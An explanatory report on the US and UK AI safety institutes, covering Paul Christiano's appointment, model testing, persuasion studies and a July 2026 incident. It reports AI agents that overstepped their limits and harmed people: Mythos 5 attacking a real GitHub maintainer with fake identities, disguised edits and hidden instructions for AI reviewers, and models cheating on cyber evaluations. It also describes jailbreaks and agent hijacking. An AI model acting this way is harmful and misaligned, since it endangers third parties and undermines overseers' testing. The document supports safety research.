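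NIST called RLHF "a foundational technical AI safety technique" when it announced Christiano's appointment. Christiano led a team that scaled the method up for production, according to AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, and AI companies went on to use it to turn language models into chatbots. A large part of his record was therefore practical work, not theorizing about distant catastrophe.

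Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Through this work, he came to NIST with rare experience of testing unreleased models. He had also advised the UK taskforce.

Christiano did have ties to effective altruism. A profile on the EA Forum describes him as a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work with close links to the movement. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied extinction risks, and a board member of Ought, a nonprofit AI laboratory.

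Christiano also had close ties to AI companies. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which drew on *Financial Times* reporting, described him as a former housemate of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. He also belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, until he joined the US institute in 2024.

Christiano was about to test AI companies' products for the government, so his seat on the trust overseeing one of those companies seems a more serious problem than his belief in effective altruism. But it was also easier to fix, because leaving the trust, as he did, was simpler than changing his opinions.

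### What Christiano has predicted

Much of the coverage of the appointment focused on one number. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted an Ars Technica article that said Christiano was known for predicting "a 50 percent chance AI development could end in 'doom.'" (The headline was wrong about the job, since Kelly ran the institute.)

As quoted, the prediction has no time limit and does not define doom. A 50 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is a very different forecast from a 50 percent chance that AI eventually leaves humanity worse off than it could have been. The quotation also leaves unclear whether the figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing to reduce the danger.

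Christiano gave more precise estimates in September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). All things considered, he put the risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leads to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said the figures expressed his subjective beliefs and gave a rough idea of the size of the problem. He did not claim to have a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

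His argument starts from the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Christiano thinks this loop might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligent systems. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and such an agent might learn to hide its mistakes, gather resources or weaken human control where that leads to more reward. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment methods, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and he thinks most people could then die.

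Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He thought it would be significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed and took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

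Christiano's one-year figures from September and November may reflect the same view, since 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. Neither is comparable to the "50 percent" from 2024, which was for a vaguer outcome over an unstated period.

These later estimates played no part in the dispute over his appointment, but they help to explain it. They are one well-informed person's judgements, and Christiano presents them that way. The agency's scientists trace even a temperature reading back to a national standard, so some people there were bound to find it odd that a future colleague had estimated the probability of the world ending.

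### The reported threats to resign

NIST was already facing questions about its links to outside AI safety groups. In mid-December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the agency about its planned research grants connected to the institute. According to a Politico report quoted by VentureBeat, they criticised NIST's "lack of transparency" and its failure to announce a competitive process. They were particularly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, one of the UK taskforce's partners, which had links to technology billionaires, AI companies and effective altruism.

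The letter was about grants and came four months before NIST announced Christiano's appointment, so it is not evidence that Congress opposed him. But Christiano's critics soon repeated the lawmakers' complaint that the agency was choosing outsiders behind closed doors.

VentureBeat published its story in March 2024, on the day Schumer announced the institute's funding. Citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, it reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, and described an "internal crisis" at the agency. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself.

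VentureBeat cited two sources but didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to resign. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded to the site's questions when it published the story. The article also wasn't neutral about effective altruism, which it said many people regarded as "a cult-like group".

The main objection VentureBeat reported was that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority) could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Ars Technica later reported a similar worry about science. Some people feared that by hiring an "AI doomer", NIST would encourage thinking that critics regarded as "sheer speculation".

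Whether this was a good objection depends on what Christiano's job involved. According to his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he would design and conduct tests, focusing on abilities that matter for national security, and advise on how to do such evaluations and reduce any risks found. A tester who expects a catastrophe cannot make a model answer a chemistry question beyond its ability, and other scientists can repeat the test and compare the results.

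But a tester also has to decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model, and what score should worry political or military leaders. The tester's expectations could easily influence those decisions. The obvious safeguard was to have sceptical colleagues check the methods, and NIST had several such people if VentureBeat's sources were right.

Critics of effective altruism also argued that its followers' concern with a future catastrophe drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cyberattacks. This is a serious argument about how a government should divide its effort, but the rest of the institute's leadership is evidence against applying it here. Raimondo appointed Reich and Latonero on the same day as Christiano, and both had spent much of their careers on the social effects of technology.

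The complaint about a rushed process is harder to judge. NIST's announcement confirmed that Raimondo had named Christiano, but she had also named the other six leaders, so her involvement doesn't prove that he received special treatment. But the department never published how it had compared him with other candidates. Kaushik's defence of fast hiring explains why the institute was in a hurry, but not why the agency's own scientists should have been the last to find out, if they were.

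Kaushik also gave the most specific defence of Christiano himself. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order required. That is true of only part of the work. Christiano knew how to find out what a language model could do, which very few people in government did. But his training was in mathematics and computer science, and the institute would also have needed a biologist to judge whether a model's advice about growing a virus would work.

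Kaushik's support also came with reservations. In the same interview, he said he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, and that the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for keeping appointments "true to science". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the agency was going to lose its best scientists over the choice.

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, publicly backed the new leaders, saying they would help to establish "the measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI, a phrase likely to reassure her staff. But agency heads rarely criticise new colleagues in a press release, so her statement is weak evidence of what she or her scientists thought in private.

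Nobody has documented a resignation over the appointment. Ars Technica looked for one in April 2024, after the announcement, and found no public statement from any NIST employee who was considering leaving. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, so a scientist could have left over the appointment without the public learning of it. Some people at NIST probably objected, since the reported concerns fit the agency's culture and VentureBeat had more than one source. But there is little evidence of a crisis, and Raimondo appointed Christiano despite any threats to resign.

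### From head of AI safety to part-time adviser

Despite the dispute, Christiano kept a senior technical role after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and after the institute became CAISI that June. Political appointees usually leave when a new president takes office, but VentureBeat had noted that his job was not a political one. On his website, he describes himself as the former technical lead of the institute under both names.

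The Trump administration had no obvious reason to keep Christiano, whom Biden's commerce secretary had chosen. It may have decided that he was good at the job, or it may have had nobody to replace him. Either way, two administrations with very different views on AI safety were willing to employ him.

He gave up the lead role during the following year. By June 2026 his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a technical advisor to CAISI. By July he had returned to ARC as its executive director and was working for CAISI one day a week as a special government employee, a status that lets outside experts serve for a limited number of days a year and keep other jobs. He seems to have left in stages, and there is no sign that the old dispute contributed.

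Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on its safety and security committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He hoped to help OpenAI do better, and said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

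Press reports differed on whether Christiano had left the government. Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised "a government safety office" in the Commerce Department, a description that fits CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation listed him as a current senior technical advisor at CAISI and said he would recuse himself from all government matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model.

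The wider recusal makes sense, because a director of OpenAI has an interest in how its competitors' models perform. It also means Christiano can no longer take part in the work NIST hired him to do.

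## What has the UK institute done?

The UK institute began testing AI models in 2023, and testing is still its main work. It also writes software for other testers, runs experiments on how AI influences people, and funds outside research on alignment. Some of this work follows directly from the AI safety community's worry about losing control of AI, and the rest is the kind of work a cybersecurity company or a university psychology department might do.

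### How a model test runs

Before the institute can test an unreleased model, it has to agree with the developer on what access its staff will have, and they often need more than customers get. Developers usually run filters called classifiers alongside their models to block requests for help with hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute can disable these filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". With the filters on, a test might show only that they work, not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

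The testers then choose tasks. The AI Safety Institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, models' ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. The cheapest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which tests its knowledge reasonably well. But a model that does well in an exam may be no use to someone who needs help with the long series of practical decisions involved in growing a virus. The institute has therefore also worked on longer tasks that test models as scientific assistants.

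The institute tests AI systems' hacking ability in two ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, describes a suite of 96 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. On a range, an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack, step by step, without human help.

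Most of the comparison with human experts comes from how the institute grades the tasks. It uses 70 of the 96 narrow tasks to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with up to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The grades are judgements about what such people can typically do, so a good score on the expert tasks does not mean the model beat an expert in a direct comparison. Each of the eight expert tasks also counts for an eighth of the score at that level.

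The institute reports weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, citing DSIT's annual report. The institute also informs ministers and other parts of government, particularly the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend themselves against hackers.

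Completing an attack shows that a model has the skill to do so, at least under the test's conditions, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. The institute found that giving agents more computing power raised their success rates and changed how fast the best models seemed to be improving, so a model that fails with little computing power may succeed with more. Tests can also overstate a model's skill. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that looks up an answer instead of breaking into the practice network, for example, could get credit for a skill it hasn't demonstrated. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score.

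### Company access

The institute has signed research agreements with more companies since receiving its first promises from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

The institute's access has also deepened in at least one respect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but customers often see only a summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the institute's staff, used the full reasoning of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is still much less access than having the models' weights, but it lets a tester see what a model wrote just before it did something wrong.

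The institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri described how fragile this arrangement had become by September 2026, when the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

The interruption was short, but a few weeks matter a great deal to a body whose purpose is to test models before release. Good relations with companies cannot solve this problem, because a developer may be happy to share its models with the British government and still do what its own government asks.

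The institute has not responded by asking for legal powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), UK AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop shared standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support British companies that check AI systems for others.

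### Inspect

In spring 2024, the AI Safety Institute released Inspect, the software it wrote to run its evaluations, as open source, so anyone can use or modify it for free. A tester supplies the tasks, picks a model, and decides what instructions and tools the model will have and how to score its work. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what happens. It can handle long conversations and have one model grade another's answers. Automated grading saves a lot of human time, but the graders make mistakes, and the institute later published a statistical method for checking how reliable they are.

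In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released tools for isolating agents from other computers, searching records of the agents' work, and deciding when a test has run long enough. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook that made more of its research software public.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. The UK institute also promotes common methods through an international network of ten members, among them Japan, Kenya and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul that July and has completed its first guidance on best practice.

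If two testers both use Inspect and get different scores from the same model, one can rerun the other's test with the same settings and look for the cause. But they can't use Inspect to find out whether the tasks were worth running, and institutes that use each other's tests may miss the same problems.

### Trends in hacking ability

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The report drew on two years of evaluations and aimed to explain to non-specialists where AI was heading, which is hard to work out from separate tests of individual models.

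In spring 2026 the institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, that the doubling was speeding up, and that the newest models had exceeded this trend. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had measured. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

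Both are closed models, whose developers can monitor customers and ban those who misuse them. Nobody can do that with open-weight models, so the institute's July 2026 study measured how far they lagged behind closed ones. It combined results from two kinds of test and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The shorter estimate comes from the 70 narrow tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

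The longer estimate comes from a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking when it came out. The headline figure therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look better than it was on long attacks.

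DeepSeek's advantage was price. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the same money, an attacker could make about 40 times as many attempts with DeepSeek, and so may not need the better model.

The study has several limits. The ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. The institute also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap is also backward-looking. The open models had caught up with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, before the big jumps in April, and the study couldn't show how soon they would match those jumps. A joint test with the US institute later that month found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the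 leading American closed models.

### Persuasion

The institute also studies persuasion, which matters to the AI safety community because an AI system with the wrong goals might persuade its human overseers to approve something they should stop. The researchers, however, come from a different tradition. The most senior is Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, and the lead author of the main study is Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the institute. *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026) describes a multi-year programme with more than 100,000 participants.

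*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers released the study in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and revised it in November.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

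The researchers wanted to give the humans a good chance, so they ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. Finally, they hired professional canvassers from a fundraising company at £140 an hour.

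| Persuader | Number | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human scored higher than the AI's average.

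The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner said something false. Developers could presumably make a persuasive model more honest, but its audience gives them little incentive to do so.

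In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, whose company had raised money for that charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

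The experiments are strong evidence about text conversations with willing strangers. They don't show how canvassers would have done in person, or how many people would argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes without being paid. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results are evidence of its ability to do so, but not of whether it would try to manipulate anyone unprompted.

### Attacking safeguards

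Xander Davies's team attacks the safeguards that make a model's dangerous skills harder to use, such as filters and training to refuse certain requests. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

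This kind of test can prove that a safeguard is vulnerable but not that it is secure, since someone else may think of a better attack even after a month of failed ones.

Open-weight models need a different kind of protection, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities. It also reported that further training might restore what the developer had left out.

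### Alignment research and grants

The AI Safety Institute announced its work on safety cases, Geoffrey Irving's main project, in August 2024. That November it published a template for "inability" arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. These arguments rely on models failing tests, so they are only as strong as the testers' efforts to make the models succeed. Once a model acquires the skill, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

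The institute has studied both what models can do and how they behave. RepliBench, published in April 2025, measures whether models have the abilities they would need to replicate autonomously, which ARC Evals' early tests also examined.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, although two Anthropic models often refused to take part in the research. Sabotage is harder to detect than refusal because it could be a small error in a long program that looks like an honest mistake, so the tests could have missed some. The institute also studies AI control, or ways to use a model safely even when nobody can be sure of its intentions.

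The institute now directs much of its support for alignment research to people outside government. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on making society safer as AI spreads, and in April 2025 it announced 20 recipients. The Alignment Project is larger and closer to the safety community's core interests. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funds to £27 million, which would average £450,000 per project if these projects received all of it. Such grants let the institute draw on researchers it could never hire, but it will take years to find out whether the projects produce anything developers can use.

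The institute also coordinated the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an attempt to give governments a summary of the evidence on AI's progress and risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the interim version appeared in May 2024. Reports of this kind are useful because they set out where experts disagree, which a minister would struggle to learn from any one expert, but they add no new test results.

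### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent in a hacking test had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. The institute stopped all related tests within an hour.

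The agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network as part of a comparison between an old cyber range and a new one. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately.

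UK AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included such actions.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. It researched a software project's maintainers, proposed a malicious change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the code. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its GitHub login details so that other agents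 on the same test could use them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It later said the incident had occurred in "a controlled evaluation". This seems to overstate how controlled the evaluation was, since the person who stopped the attack worked outside the institute and presumably did not know that a government test was under way.

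The institute accepted part of the blame. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The security team caught the agent only because its general monitoring happened to flag the Tor traffic.

### Why did the model attack real people?

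Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but it treated the people there as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly, Davies and three colleagues at the institute tried to find out why, and published their results in October.

The researchers first replayed the attack. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its record of earlier work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

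After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

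The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on with its attack. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

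The researchers called this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models too strongly for completing tasks. The one-sided errors are good evidence that something other than the facts was driving the conclusion. The training explanation is more speculative, as the researchers acknowledged, because they knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also had to rely largely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

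A second experiment tested whether the incident was a one-off. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
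| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 went through with an attack, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of setting up an account, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

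Even that is not fully reassuring, because Anthropic's newer models suspected that they were in a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the idea in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with real targets, since it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fake results.

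Simulated tests will always have this weakness to some degree, and the July incident is valuable evidence partly because it was real. Mythos 5 wrote that nobody real was involved when a real person was, so a tester should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model makes that claim. An automated monitor that accepts a model's written reasoning as true could make the same mistake.

### Changes after the incident

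The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. The NCSC helped with this work. The institute was then able to resume most of its testing, though it described the changes as only a first phase.

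UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets out the new principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is sensible, but real attackers have the internet, so a model that can reach only a few approved websites during a test may look less dangerous than it is. The institute hopes finer controls will keep its tests realistic.

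It also agreed to give the records of the incident to METR for an independent review. METR has no stake in Mythos 5 and did not run the test, but it was one of the taskforce's partners in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals.

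## What has the US institute done?

The US institute also tests AI models, but it publishes much less about them than the UK institute does. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and released results from only a handful. Since it became CAISI in June 2025, every report it has published on particular models has been about Chinese ones, with American models included for comparison.

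### Agreements with American companies

The institute signed its first agreements with AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both companies agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* didn't say which earlier partnerships the institute had renegotiated, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* took them to be the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

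According to NIST, developers often give the institute versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of the government can join in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 with experts from several agencies.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where a US tester could ask directly about a dangerous virus instead of a harmless stand-in like the one the UK taskforce used in 2023. NIST hasn't said how often the institute runs such tests.

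### Joint tests with the UK

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared each model with earlier ones on hacking, biology and software development, and found that o1 was better at hacking exercises than the earlier models. They also found that known jailbreaks defeated most of the safeguards they tested on Sonnet.

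These reports described the models' abilities but did not assess whether either model was safe to release. They were still unusual, because two governments had examined a company's new product with its consent and published their findings. The US institute has not published a full report of this kind on an American model since.

The partnership continued, and in July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on "The Last Ones", the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

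The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The hardest goal is to make the browser run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best models succeeded on about 20 flaws. Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network, but it was much worse at building the most serious kind of attack on well-maintained software.

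### Guidance and outside partners

In July 2024 the institute published its first major guidance, a draft on the misuse of AI models. It advised developers to work out how someone might use a planned model to cause serious harm, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once they could manage that risk. A second draft followed in January 2025. Both drafts were voluntary. NIST's list of the institute's announcements, which runs to November 2026, does not include a final version.

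A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations helped the institute with this early work. It held its first in-person meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024. A consortium of this size can tell an agency whether its advice is practical, but it is less likely to agree on anything that would be expensive for its members.

The institute worked abroad through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation, and science". NIST still announces the network's publications.

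### The first DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the institute published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told the institute to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

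NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The institute also tested the models for vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

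R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. This result matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary users, because jailbreaking requires a user with bad intent, while someone can fall victim to hijacking just by asking an agent to read their email.

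Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results supported the claim that DeepSeek's models were weaker and easier to attack. They gave less support to his general warning about foreign AI, because the institute had tested only three foreign models, all from DeepSeek.

The claim about cost was also fragile. The institute found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, but this compared only two products at their 2025 prices, which the companies could change at any time.

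### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The institute explained its method in more detail in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

To get a single number for each model, the institute borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

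p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The institute estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
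| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | Not given | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
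| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

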